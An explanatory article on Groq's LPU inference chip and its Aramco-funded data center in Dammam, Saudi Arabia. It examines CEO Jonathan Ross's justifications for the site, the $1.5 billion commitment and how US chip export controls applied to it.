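# Jonathan Ross and Groq's AI data center in Saudi Arabia

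## From the Aramco agreement to the $1.5 billion commitment, 2024 to February 2025

Groq is an American company that designs chips for running AI models and sells access to them over the internet. It is unrelated to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2024 Groq shipped about 19,000 of its chips to a data center in Dammam, in eastern Saudi Arabia, with funding from the state oil company Aramco. On 10 February 2025 Groq announced that Saudi Arabia had committed $1.5 billion to expanding the site.

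Jonathan Ross, Groq's chief executive throughout this period, had previously worked at Google. In an interview for Masters of Scale's *With Groq, Jonathan Ross is taking AI inference to new speeds*, he said he had started Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), as a side project. Data Center Dynamics, in *Groq secures $1.5bn from Saudi Arabia to expand AI inference infrastructure*, reported only that he helped lead the chip's development. After news of the TPU spread, other companies tried to hire him, and one argued that he should help ensure Google was not the only company with such a chip. Ross thought it would not be much better for two companies to have one, and said he co-founded Groq in 2016 so that everyone could get access.

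Groq's business is inference, which means running a finished AI model to produce answers. Training, the earlier stage, creates the model by adjusting its internal numbers over a huge body of data. A developer pays for training up front and for inference every time a user asks a question. Ross told Masters of Scale that a company typically needs 10 to 20 times as much hardware for inference as for training, and he advised customers to keep buying Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) for training. Groq's Mark Heaps told Data Center Dynamics that the Dammam site would do no training.

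The Saudi interest came from Vision 2030, the government's program for making the economy less dependent on oil. Data centers suit that program fairly well, since they use cheap energy and land to provide a service the country can sell abroad. Aramco Digital, a technology subsidiary Aramco had already set up, became Groq's partner.

### How the LPU works

Groq calls its chip the Language Processing Unit, or LPU. The design responds to a particular bottleneck. A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers fixed in training, and it writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token the hardware has to go through the weights again. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a GPU keeps that data in separate memory chips beside the processor. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large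 Language Models*, conclude that the movement of data, more than arithmetic, sets the speed of this phase. For a single user there is a simple lower bound:

time per token ≥ size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth

where bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read per second.

Groq designed its chip to work without external memory. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version, then called the Tensor Streaming Processor. It measures 25 by 29 millimeters and has 220 mebibytes (about 230 megabytes) of memory on the same silicon as the arithmetic units. Patel and Singh put the bandwidth of that memory at about 80 terabytes per second, roughly ten times what the best external memory offers. However, the memory is so small that a single LPU cannot hold even a small language model.

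Groq splits the model across chips, each of which permanently holds one slice of the weights, does its share of the calculation and passes the intermediate result to the next chips. Ross compared this to an assembly line. The comparison also applies inside each chip, where data flows sideways past fixed groups of units. Some groups multiply matrices, some do simpler arithmetic and some rearrange data, and each takes what it needs as the data passes.

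An assembly line of this kind only works if every part arrives on time. Ordinary processors manage timing as they run. Caches keep copies of data that the processor may need again, and arbiters decide which request goes first when two collide. These circuits help on average, but they make it impossible to predict exactly how long an operation will take. Abts and colleagues removed them. The compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, works out in advance the clock cycle on which each piece of data will reach each unit, and it inserts idle instructions of an exact length where one operation has to wait for another. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) extended this software control to networks of many chips.

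*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) reports an independent test of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on 72 Groq cards and on one Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020. The formula above gives at least 8.4 milliseconds per token on the A100, based on about 13.5 gigabytes of weights and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. The A100 took 12 to 14 milliseconds, and the Groq system took about 3. Reading the weights would take the 72 Groq chips only about 0.17 milliseconds, even if they read their slices one after another. The rest of the time presumably went to calculation, traffic between chips and the ordinary processor that chose each token.

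In the same test, the small model and the working memory for one conversation nearly filled the 72 Groq cards, which together held 15.42 gibibytes. The A100 was also much faster at reading the user's prompt, because a GPU can process the whole prompt at once. The program Groq supplied read one token at a time and took about 4 seconds for 1,600 tokens, compared with a tenth of a second on the GPU. When the A100 served more than four users together, its total output exceeded that of the Groq system, which could handle only one request at a time. Groq's commercial service runs different software, so these results do not measure the performance of the Dammam data center. They do suggest that the chip is good at answering an individual user quickly, and that a system needs many chips because each holds little memory.

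According to Patel and Singh, a 70-billion-weight model runs on about 576 LPUs in nine racks and produces some 300 tokens per second for each user, around ten times the rate of Nvidia's later H100. At 576 LPUs per copy, 19,000 LPUs could hold about 33 copies of the model. Their combined memory is about 4.4 terabytes, about the same as 23 of Google's current Ironwood TPUs. A GPU or TPU holds hundreds of times more data than an LPU but reads it far more slowly, so Groq's chip counts are a poor guide to how its sites compare with data centers full of GPUs.

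### The agreement and the installation

Groq and Aramco Digital signed a memorandum of understanding in March 2024 at LEAP, an annual technology conference in Riyadh. On 12 September, around the time of a second Riyadh conference, they announced a partnership to build what they called the world's largest inferencing data center (Groq, 2024). They promised billions of tokens a day by the end of 2024 and hundreds of billions a day in 2025. Aramco Digital would sell access through its online marketplace, nawat.

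In an interview in Riyadh, Ross said the center would open with 19,000 LPUs by the end of the year and might later grow to 200,000, The Star reported in *Chip startup Groq backs Saudi AI ambitions* (2024). Aramco would pay for the center, and Groq would operate it. Ross put the cost "in the order of nine figures" (between $100 million and $1 billion). Groq said it did not expect trouble from US export rules, and by February 2025 it said it held the licenses it needed.

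Middle East AI News reported in *Groq LPUs ship to Saudi to build world's largest AI infrastructure cluster* that the hardware shipped in the second half of December, in hundreds of racks holding "tens of thousands" of LPUs. The number of racks roughly fits the September plan, since 19,000 chips would fill about 264 racks at 72 cards each, as in the system that Usami and colleagues tested. "Tens of thousands" looks like a loose description of the same cargo. Ross was almost certainly rounding up when he later spoke of "almost 20,000 chips", since he said on stage in February that 19,000 were in service. All these counts come from Groq, and no outside auditor appears to have checked them.

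Groq wrote in its February press release, *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025), that it had brought the cluster online "in just eight days", but Ross told Masters of Scale that the chips were serving traffic 51 days after Groq signed the contract. Both figures can be true if they measure different periods. Ross's 51 days start with the signing and must include preparing and flying in the equipment. The eight days most likely cover only the work on site, from the arrival of the racks to a running system, though Groq did not say when it started counting. Ross blurred the distinction between these periods when he wrote on LinkedIn that Groq had built the cluster in 51 days.

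His figure also helps to date the contract. If the cluster went live at the end of December, Groq signed around 10 November; a January launch would put the signing correspondingly later. Either way, the two companies announced a plan in September, and the binding contract followed some weeks later. Ross's remark that they decided on the project about four months before completing it fits this order.

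Whether the site met its deadline depends on what counts as opening. Groq dated the cluster to December 2024, but in January Middle East AI News described a minor delay and still expected the service to launch within weeks. It later reported that the teams had worked through the holidays to build and configure the systems. The first racks probably ran in December, with customers added gradually.

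The center's output is less certain than its schedule. Ross had set a target of 25 million tokens per second by the end of March 2025. Middle East AI News attached that target to the Dammam center in its report on the shipment, but its article *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025) attributed it to Groq without tying it to the site. Spread over 19,000 chips, the target would be about 1,300 tokens per second per chip. That is a lot for a chip that needs hundreds of others to hold one large model, but it is impossible to tell how realistic the target was without knowing which model Ross had in mind and whether he counted the tokens in users' prompts. A further goal of one billion tokens per second, forty times higher, depended on Aramco's continued investment.

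### The LEAP announcement and the $1.5 billion

Ross presented the working center at LEAP on 10 February 2025 with Tareq Amin, by then the former chief executive of Aramco Digital, and Ahmad Al-Khowaiter, Aramco's chief technology officer. They gave live demonstrations of a model built for step-by-step reasoning, speech generators in English and Arabic, and ALLaM, an Arabic and English language model developed by the Saudi government's data and AI authority. According to Groq (2025), the models ran from Dammam. The demonstration is decent evidence that the site worked and could host a Saudi model, but little evidence of its capacity. Groq was not the only company hosting ALLaM, since Qualcomm introduced the model on its own cloud at the same conference.

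Dammam became the second region of GroqCloud, the online service through which Groq's customers use its chips. Ross said that most of the use was commercial and that much of the traffic came from outside Saudi Arabia. Groq had also narrowed its claim about the center's size, from the "world's largest" in September to the largest inference cluster in the region.

Sources differ on who was to provide the $1.5 billion. Groq described a "$1.5 billion commitment from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia" for expanded delivery of its inference infrastructure, which makes the Saudi state the payer and Groq the supplier. The Saudi communications ministry (MCIT), in *Saudi Arabia Solidifies Its Position as a Regional and Global Hub* (2025), reported that Groq and Aramco Digital had announced a $1.5 billion investment, but did not indicate who would contribute what. Middle East AI News called it a combined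 investment by Aramco and Groq.

The ministry had a reason to prefer the word "investment", since it counted the deal toward the conference's headline total of $14.9 billion. That total also included pledges by foreign companies to spend money in the kingdom, such as $500 million from Salesforce and $150 million from Tencent. If Groq's account is right, its part of the total was largely Saudi money going to an American supplier.

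Reuters had the most concrete description. Groq told the agency that it would receive funds during 2025 to expand the existing data center (Sophia and Nellis, 2025, *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia*). That supports the interpretation that Saudi money was going to Groq, but it doesn't establish whether the Saudis would get shares in the company, the chips themselves, or the use of them in return.

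A purchase of Groq shares is the least likely explanation for the $1.5 billion. Investors had valued Groq at $2.8 billion in August 2024, when it raised $640 million. Had the Saudis invested $1.5 billion at that price, they would have owned about 35 percent of the company, yet neither Groq nor the ministry mentioned a stake. Stronger evidence came in July 2025 from the Reuters article *AI chip startup Groq discusses $6 billion valuation, The Information reports* (2025), which relayed that Groq had told investors to expect about $500 million in revenue that year from its Saudi contracts. Money paid for new shares does not count as revenue. According to the same article, Groq was also seeking $300 million to $500 million from investors to fulfill the Saudi deal. A supplier that must build equipment before its customer pays would need such funding, but so would a partner covering part of the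 cost itself, so the ministry's version cannot be ruled out entirely.

The commitment was therefore most probably a purchase of chips, services or both. Groq and its Saudi partners did not disclose the split between the two, the payment schedule, who would own the added hardware, or what conditions Groq had to meet to collect the full sum.

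## How Ross justified placing American AI compute in Saudi Arabia, 2025

Ross gave his reasons for building in Saudi Arabia piecemeal, mostly in interviews after the Dammam site was running. He argued that computing should go where energy is plentiful, that a data center can answer AI queries from almost any distance, that access to AI should not be controlled by just a few companies, and that countries need their own compute. The claims about energy and distance can be checked with simple arithmetic. The argument that countries need their own compute is harder to reconcile with those claims, since a country that can cheaply buy answers from Dammam has less reason to build a data center at home.

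### Moving data instead of energy

In October 2025 Ross told CNBC at the Future Investment Initiative, an investment conference in Riyadh, that energy is hard to export because it is physical and transmission lines are expensive. Data, he said, "is very cheap to move", according to the interview text that Newsio republished. He proposed to "move the data here, put the compute here", run the models in the kingdom and send back the results. He advised against building next to people, because land there is expensive and the energy is already in use.

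Ross is right that data costs little to move, since a 1,000-token answer is only about four kilobytes of text. But distance adds delay. Ross told Masters of Scale that training is "a bit of a local game" but inference is "a global game", and that Groq could complete a query faster than anyone else "even from halfway around the world".

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the shortest possible delay is:

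round trip = 2 × distance ÷ 200,000 km per second

The table compares this delay with the time an LPU system takes to generate an answer at 534 tokens per second, a record speed that Ross cited in MEED's *AI chip manufacturer to set up in Saudi Arabia*.

| From Dammam to | Frankfurt | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | 4,400 km | 12,800 km |
| Round trip in fiber | 44 ms | 128 ms |
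| Delay relative to generating 1,000 tokens (1.87 s) | 2% | 7% |
| Delay relative to generating 50 tokens (94 ms) | 47% | 137% |

Real cables take longer routes and network equipment adds its own delay, so the true figures could easily be twice as high. Even then, distance hardly matters for a long answer. Suppose a user in California can choose between a nearby GPU producing 30 tokens per second and LPUs in Dammam producing 300, roughly the rates Patel and Singh gave for a large model. On the table's figures, the answer from Dammam would overtake the local one by the fifth token. (This leaves out the time needed to read the prompt, at which the GPU did much better in the test by Usami and colleagues.)

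Network delay matters more in short exchanges. An AI agent that makes 100 requests in sequence, each producing 50 tokens, would spend about 13 seconds on the network between California and Dammam and 9 seconds generating text. However, in May 2026 the technology newsletter Stratechery argued that speed won't matter when humans aren't involved. If so, the case for remote data centers would be stronger, but customers would have less reason to pay for Groq's fast chips.

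In a July 2025 interview, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Groq CEO Jonathan Ross* (2025), Ross cited data showing that a response 100 milliseconds faster raises engagement or conversion by about 8 percent on desktop computers and over 30 percent on mobile phones. By that measure, serving Californians from Dammam would be a poor idea if Groq had available chips closer to them.

In practice, Groq served requests more regionally than Ross's phrase suggests. Ian Andrew, its chief revenue officer, said in Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia to be global kingpin of AI grunt work* that proximity influenced which site served a request. Dammam's traffic came mostly from the Middle East, North Africa, West Asia and Europe. This is close to Ross's plan, as he described it to The Star in 2024, for a hub serving the Middle East, Africa and India.

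### The price of power and its availability

The energy argument could be that Saudi electricity is cheap, or that a data center can get a lot of it without waiting. To see which matters more, suppose an accelerator (any chip specialized for AI) costs $30,000 and draws 1 kilowatt all year, and electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Saudi Arabia and 10 cents elsewhere. These figures are illustrative, not Groq's prices.

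yearly saving = 1 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.05 = $438

In a September 2025 interview on the podcast The Twenty Minute VC, *OpenAI and Anthropic Will Build Their Own Chips*, Ross discussed the industry practice of writing chips off over three to five years. On that schedule the accelerator loses $6,000 to $10,000 of its value each year, and the saving from cheaper electricity offsets only about 4 to 7 percent of that loss. With yearly upgrades, which Ross favored, the saving would offset 1.5 percent. The Gulf climate reduces the saving further, by $88 a year if cooling takes an extra 0.2 kilowatts.

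The result is probably similar for Groq's chips. If the first 19,000 cost $100 million, the least that Ross's "nine figures" could mean, each cost about $5,300, including whatever else that sum covered. If each chip draws a quarter of a kilowatt, that is about $21,000 per kilowatt. Ross said LPUs use about a third as much electricity per token as GPUs, which makes the price of power even less important to Groq than to its competitors.

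Available power is worth much more than cheap power. An accelerator sitting idle without a power connection loses $500 to $830 of its value every month, so starting one month earlier is worth more than a full year of cheap electricity. Ross's statements mostly fit this argument. He spoke to CNBC of "excess energy" and of places where energy is "underutilized", and he told Masters of Scale that people can only have as much AI as they have energy to run it.

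The price of electricity becomes more important as chips age. Ross pointed out on the podcast that a new chip has to earn back its purchase price, but an old one only has to earn more than it costs to run. Electricity is a large part of that cost, so a site with cheap power can keep running old chips after owners elsewhere have switched theirs off. This would be an advantage for Saudi Arabia, although a less glamorous one than Ross described.

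The first installation probably did not need a Saudi energy surplus. At a quarter of a kilowatt each, 19,000 chips draw about 5 megawatts, which many places could supply. Groq opened a data center in Helsinki in less than a month in mid-2025. A surplus would matter for a much larger site, and Andrew told Computer Weekly that Groq would probably install over 3.5 million LPUs in Saudi Arabia during 2025, which would draw nearly 900 megawatts. But he called his calculation rough, and the figure looks far too high, since $1.5 billion spread over that many chips comes to about $430 each.

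Amrik Sangha, a lawyer at Gateley who advises companies building data centers in the Gulf, disputed that the region had capacity to spare. He told Computer Weekly that it was still building for its own growing demand, and that Gulf countries more often ran their services on data centers abroad. That may well have been true of existing data centers in 2025, but Ross's argument was about energy for new ones. Later deals also suggest that exporting compute is feasible. In October 2026, HUMAIN, the AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced new capacity that included 50 megawatts for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

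Money seems to explain Groq's choice of Saudi Arabia at least as well as energy does. Other places also have plenty of energy, including Norway, where Groq had planned a site of about 130,000 chips with a partner. Saudi Arabia offered a customer with a great deal of money. The $1.5 billion commitment was more than twice the $640 million that Groq had raised from investors in 2024. Ross acknowledged this side of the project in The Decoder's *Oil giant builds world's largest AI inference center in Saudi Arabia*, saying Aramco was planning "massive capital deployments" to help diversify the economy.

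### Wider access and national compute

Ross's worry about concentration came from his reason for founding Groq, which was that everyone should be able to use a fast AI chip. He told Masters of Scale that people are left out when compute is too expensive or scarce, and that some customers who had paid for GPUs waited up to a year. In the TBPN interview, he said customers in Saudi Arabia had waited more than a year for GPUs, with no confirmed delivery date, before they turned to Groq. He blamed the shortage on the external memory that GPUs need, which LPUs do not use. If he was right, the Dammam data center added to the world's supply of compute instead of taking chips from other buyers.

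Middle East AI News reported that Tareq Amin also said Groq was not charging a premium and that Saudi Arabia now had the world's lowest cost for running AI models. The same article put the potential audience at more than 4 billion people. Amin gave no comparison to support his price claim, but extra capacity at ordinary prices would plausibly widen access.

Ross's argument works better for spreading the use of AI than for spreading ownership or control of it. Developers in Cairo or Karachi might get faster and cheaper answers, but they would depend on an American operator and on a site that a Saudi state company had paid for. The argument also supports building in many places and gives no particular reason to prefer Saudi Arabia.

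In a podcast interview on 29 September 2025, Ross said that "the countries that control compute will control AI" and that compute is impossible without energy. Founderboat's *Jonathan Ross Founder & CEO Grok* (2025) also quoted his warning that unless Europe quickly built more energy capacity, it would become "a tourist economy" whose visitors came to see "the quaint old buildings".

Nearly three months earlier, he had given TBPN a more practical explanation. He argued that countries wanted sovereign AI more because they could not get GPUs than because of data-sovereignty politics. He compared compute to electricity, without which a country's workers fall behind. Andrew, however, told Computer Weekly that the Saudi government and Saudi industry had wanted the cluster for data sovereignty. Both motives may have been present. A reliable supplier abroad could solve a chip shortage, but a country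 worried about control needs compute that a foreign supplier cannot withdraw.

Ross's two arguments conflict for Saudi Arabia's potential customers. His argument that data should travel to wherever energy is plentiful implies that Europe could buy its inference from Dammam, but his argument that whoever controls compute controls AI implies that this would be a mistake. Saudi Arabia can accept both because it would host the compute and sell the surplus.

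Ross also said on the podcast that Chinese models such as DeepSeek's may be cheaper to train but cost about ten times as much per token to run, according to the consultancy Global Advisors (2025). He reportedly argued that China could subsidize them at home, but that costs would decide the competition for customers abroad, which he called the "away game". The podcast's episode page, 20VC's *Groq Founder, Jonathan Ross* (2025), lists DeepSeek's running cost as a topic but gives no figure.

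This would be an argument for putting efficient American chips in Dammam, close to customers whom China also hopes to win. However, Chinese models could run there too. Groq's engineers had already run Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on LPUs. The cost of running Qwen in Dammam would depend on the cost of Groq's chips and Saudi electricity. China is also still competing for users abroad. Xi Jinping has since given a major speech on making China the world's top AI provider, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The real AI race isn't about models, it's about compute*.

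Sunny Madra, Groq's chief operating officer, made a different case for selling abroad. In TBPN Digest's *Groq COO Sunny Madra on the White House AI dinner* (2025), he argued that the US government should base its export decisions on the whole American "stack", meaning chips plus the software and tools that make them useful. A foreign partner that received only the chips, he said, would own "very expensive paperweights". This was advice on export policy, but it also implies that owning the hardware gave Saudi Arabia little control.

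### Who controlled each part of the project

Saudi Arabia's control was firmest over land and power, since the site stood on Saudi territory and depended on Saudi electricity. Aramco was also looking for further locations. The Saudi side held most, though perhaps not all, of the money. Ross had said that Aramco would fund the first center, but Andrew told Computer Weekly that Groq had already spent its own money on it. Control of future payments gave the Saudis leverage over Groq's expansion, though not over the site's daily operations.

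The chips came from the United States. Ross told CNBC that they were made in upstate New York. It is unclear who owned the ones in Dammam. Ross had mentioned making LPUs in Saudi Arabia to MEED, but he gave no scope, capacity or timeline. Saudi Arabia also could not control what happened to Groq. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross and most of his team, according to Fortune's *Nvidia's Groq bet shows that the economics of AI chip building are* (2025). Aramco had spread its risk somewhat through a separate deal for chips from Cerebras, one of Groq's closest rivals. But Cerebras is also American, so that deal did little to reduce the dependence on US permission.

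Groq ran the data center. In 2024 it had said Saudi Arabia would supply 20 to 40 percent of its on-demand service, which made Dammam a working part of its international network. Groq opened a regional headquarters in the kingdom and appointed Fahad AlTurief to lead it, so the Saudi authorities at least had local managers to deal with. Aramco Digital sold access, which gave it a relationship with customers but not the ability to run the machines.

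Groq's control of the software mattered especially because the LPU relies on the compiler for its timing. A Saudi operator cut off from Groq could probably have kept running already compiled models for a while. To add a new model, it would have needed the compiler and people who understood it. Neither company said whether Aramco had a right to the compiler or to such people's help.

The Saudis had more independence in models than in compute. Ross told CNBC that ALLaM, the government's own model, drew on richer information about the region than other models did. Qualcomm also hosted ALLaM, so the Saudis could use it without Groq. Open models from other countries offered further independence, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them on suitable hardware.

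Saudi Arabia and the United States each had some legal authority over the data center. Saudi law applied to the building and the people in it, and the Saudi government could presumably have shut the site down. US export controls applied to the chips, as Sophia and Nellis noted. American law could also apply to Groq as a company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require American cloud providers to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. An American court might therefore have been able to obtain a Saudi ministry's data from the site, even if the data never left the kingdom.

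### Local data and foreign traffic

Andrew's claim that Saudi organizations could use AI without their data leaving the country is compatible with Ross's statement that Groq was "serving traffic from all around the world". Serving foreign requests in Dammam doesn't require sending Saudi requests abroad. But Andrew said that proximity affected how likely a region was to serve a request, which doesn't guarantee that Saudi requests would stay in the country. If Dammam were full or out of order, an ordinary request from Riyadh might go to another country. A bank or ministry that needed its data to stay in Saudi Arabia would want a contract and technical settings that prevented this, and would still have to trust Groq, whose systems processed the data.

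Foreign customers had the opposite problem, because a European company whose request went to Dammam was sending its data into Saudi jurisdiction. If Saudi Arabia exported more compute, other countries would have more reason to raise the data-sovereignty concern that Andrew attributed to the Saudis.

Whether Dammam counts as sovereign AI depends on which of these concerns the term covers. If it means that sensitive data can stay in the country, the site could qualify for customers with the right safeguards. If it means having compute at home when GPUs are scarce, which was closer to Ross's usage in July, Dammam helped, although Saudi users shared the chips with customers abroad and whether they had priority is unknown. Dammam did not let Saudi Arabia run and replace its AI systems without foreign permission. Ross set a demanding standard when he said on the podcast that large technology companies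 design their own chips because "you get control over your own destiny." Saudi Arabia did not meet that standard, because it had bought access to someone else's design. Even with the compiler, trained staff and a store of spare parts, it would have needed a US license for each expansion that used American chips.

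## Export rules and criticism of Gulf data centers, January 2025 to November 2026

Groq needed US permission to send its chips to Dammam because the United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, first applied them to China in October 2022, citing military uses and surveillance. A year later it extended them to more countries, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). They included Saudi Arabia because it belongs to Country Group D:4, a BIS list based on missile technology concerns. The strictest rules apply to Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

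### Why the LPU needed a license

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The formula includes the bit length because chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers. A data-center chip needs a license for Saudi Arabia if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92.

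Groq's first LPU performs more than 1 trillion operations per second per square millimeter. At 8 bits, that gives:

25 mm × 29 mm = 725 mm²

725 mm² × 1 trillion operations per second per mm² = 725 trillion operations per second

725 × 8 bits = 5,800 TPP

The chip therefore exceeds the threshold by at least a fifth. *Optimizing Foundation Model Inference on a Many-tiny-core Open-source RISC-V Platform* (2024) supports a similar result. It lists over 400,000 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle for the LPU, which comes to 5,760 TPP at 900 million cycles per second, and a peak speed equivalent to 8,000 TPP. The LPU also fails the density test, with a score of 8. Groq could not have avoided the rule by cutting the chip in half, because a half-size LPU would have a TPP of 2,900 and the same density.

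Ross presumably expected to get a license for the chips when he played down the export rules in September 2024. The Decoder reported him as saying that Groq had been open with the Commerce Department about its Saudi plans and had chosen not to sell to Chinese companies. Groq mentioned licenses to Sophia and Nellis in February 2025 but did not say how many chips they covered or what conditions came with them, so the licenses may or may not have extended to the $1.5 billion expansion.

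### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

About a month before Groq announced that expansion, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license for advanced chips worldwide, with generous exceptions for 18 allies, including Finland, where Groq later opened a data center. Saudi Arabia was in a large middle group, between those allies and the arms-embargoed countries, and faced limits on quantity. The table converts the main limits into LPUs at 5,800 TPP each.

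| Limit for a country such as Saudi Arabia | TPP | LPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases without a license, per owner per year | 26.9 million | 4,600 |
| Standard allowance for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 136,000 |
| Approved data-center company, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 273,000 |
| Approved data-center company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 873,000 |

Groq's first 19,000 chips had a combined TPP of about 110 million. They apparently would not have counted toward the national allowance, because they had left in December and BIS was to count exports from 13 January 2025. The 200,000 LPUs Ross had mentioned as a later possibility would have exceeded the allowance, even if there had been no other Saudi buyer. Washington could double the allowance for a government that gave security assurances. Otherwise, the chips' owner would have needed approval as a "validated end user", which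 involved security conditions and a long application.

The limit therefore depended on who owned the chips. A Saudi owner could have applied for the company limits in the table, but Groq, as the operator, would have needed approval too. If Groq owned them, it could have kept no more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one country outside the allied group. Its 2024 plan for Saudi Arabia to supply 20 to 40 percent of its on-demand service would almost certainly have broken that limit. Groq would have needed about 271,000 LPUs worldwide to keep even the first 19,000 in Dammam.

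The limits were poorly suited to an inference site. BIS set them to keep large training clusters out of risky places, but TPP measures only arithmetic. The first installation equaled about 7,000 of Nvidia's H100s by TPP but about 55 by memory. The rule also placed no new restrictions on access to models through apps and programming interfaces, so it would not have affected a Chinese developer sending prompts to GroqCloud.

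The rule never took effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Groq still needed licenses to export to Saudi Arabia under the older controls.

### Agreements with individual governments

The Trump administration replaced general limits on chip exports with negotiated deals. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described the two deals that accompanied the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The United Arab Emirates received a quota of 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the state-backed company G42 and the rest for American companies. The Saudi agreement was part of a $600 billion economic package and consisted mostly of investments and planned purchases, including Nvidia and AMD chips for HUMAIN.

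The end of the Diffusion Rule removed a fixed limit on chip exports to Saudi Arabia but made them harder for a company like Groq to predict. Under the rule, Groq could have calculated years ahead how many chips the country might receive. Now the number depended on individual licenses and on relations between the U.S. and Saudi governments.

Pietsch's (2025) *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* dates HUMAIN's first large approval to 19 November 2025. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, HUMAIN could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The statement did not list the requirements, which BIS was still discussing with the company. At 36,000 TPP or more per chip, the full quantity would total at least 1.26 billion TPP, well above the standard allowance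 that the Diffusion Rule would have given all of Saudi Arabia for three years.

The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called the approval a regulatory precedent. The approval had limited value to Groq because it belonged to HUMAIN. The word "equivalent" may have allowed HUMAIN to use part of it for other chips, but the Commerce Department did not explain how it would count LPUs in terms of GB300s. A large new order of LPUs would probably have come with similar security and reporting conditions.

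### Remote access and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company could not receive advanced chips without a license, but it could rent access to them abroad. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The first Dammam installation could therefore have served Chinese customers lawfully, unless Groq's licenses prohibited it.

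The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule makes an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule but kept the license requirement for Group D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia.

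"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 2,070 first-generation LPUs. By Patel and Singh's figure, a 70-billion-weight model needs around 576 of them, so a Chinese company could rent enough in Dammam to run three copies before the site exceeded the threshold.

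The threshold is harder to apply to GroqCloud's ordinary service, in which many customers share the same chips. If the rule counts only the capacity customers use, Chinese companies would have to use about 11 percent of the original Dammam site to reach the threshold. If it counts all the capacity a customer can access, one account might be enough. The rule also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them. GroqCloud's regions may well qualify, and Chinese use in Dammam and Helsinki would then count together. Morrison Foerster advised companies to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

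The requirement also applies when a data center changes customers after the chips arrive. An operator that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. GroqCloud's operator would at least need to know who owned its larger customers. Making LPUs in Saudi Arabia, an idea Ross had raised, would not have avoided US control, because the rule kept US jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with US technology.

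### Could China get the chips, or use them?

After the May 2025 Gulf deals, members of both US parties raised concerns that the chips could reach China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, complained that it was unclear how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, asked for verifiable guardrails. Neither singled out Groq, and the deals mainly concerned Nvidia chips.

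Patel and colleagues thought diversion was unlikely, because American companies or their close partners would operate most of the hardware. They quoted David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who said the government could simply send someone to count the server racks. They also favored inspections over software that reports a chip's location, because anyone with physical access to the chip can fake the report.

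The risk of chips being smuggled out is a weak objection to the Dammam site. A smuggler would have to remove about nine of the roughly 264 racks to run one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, and would still need Groq's compiler to put a new model on them. Smugglers also had less reason to try after January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing license applications case by case for exports to China of certain chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited external-memory bandwidth. One of the bureau's examples was Nvidia's H200, which is far more useful to most buyers than Groq's LPU.

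Counting a data center's racks does not control who uses its chips remotely. Patel and colleagues proposed strict identity checks for customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power, but conceded that such checks can fail. For example, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made most of the processors for Huawei's Ascend AI chips through orders from another company, Sophgo. Groq's policy of not selling to Chinese companies would help only if it covered GroqCloud accounts and Groq could identify the customers behind them. More than 800,000 developers had joined GroqCloud by early 2025, according to Middle East AI News, though very few of them could have needed thousands of LPUs.

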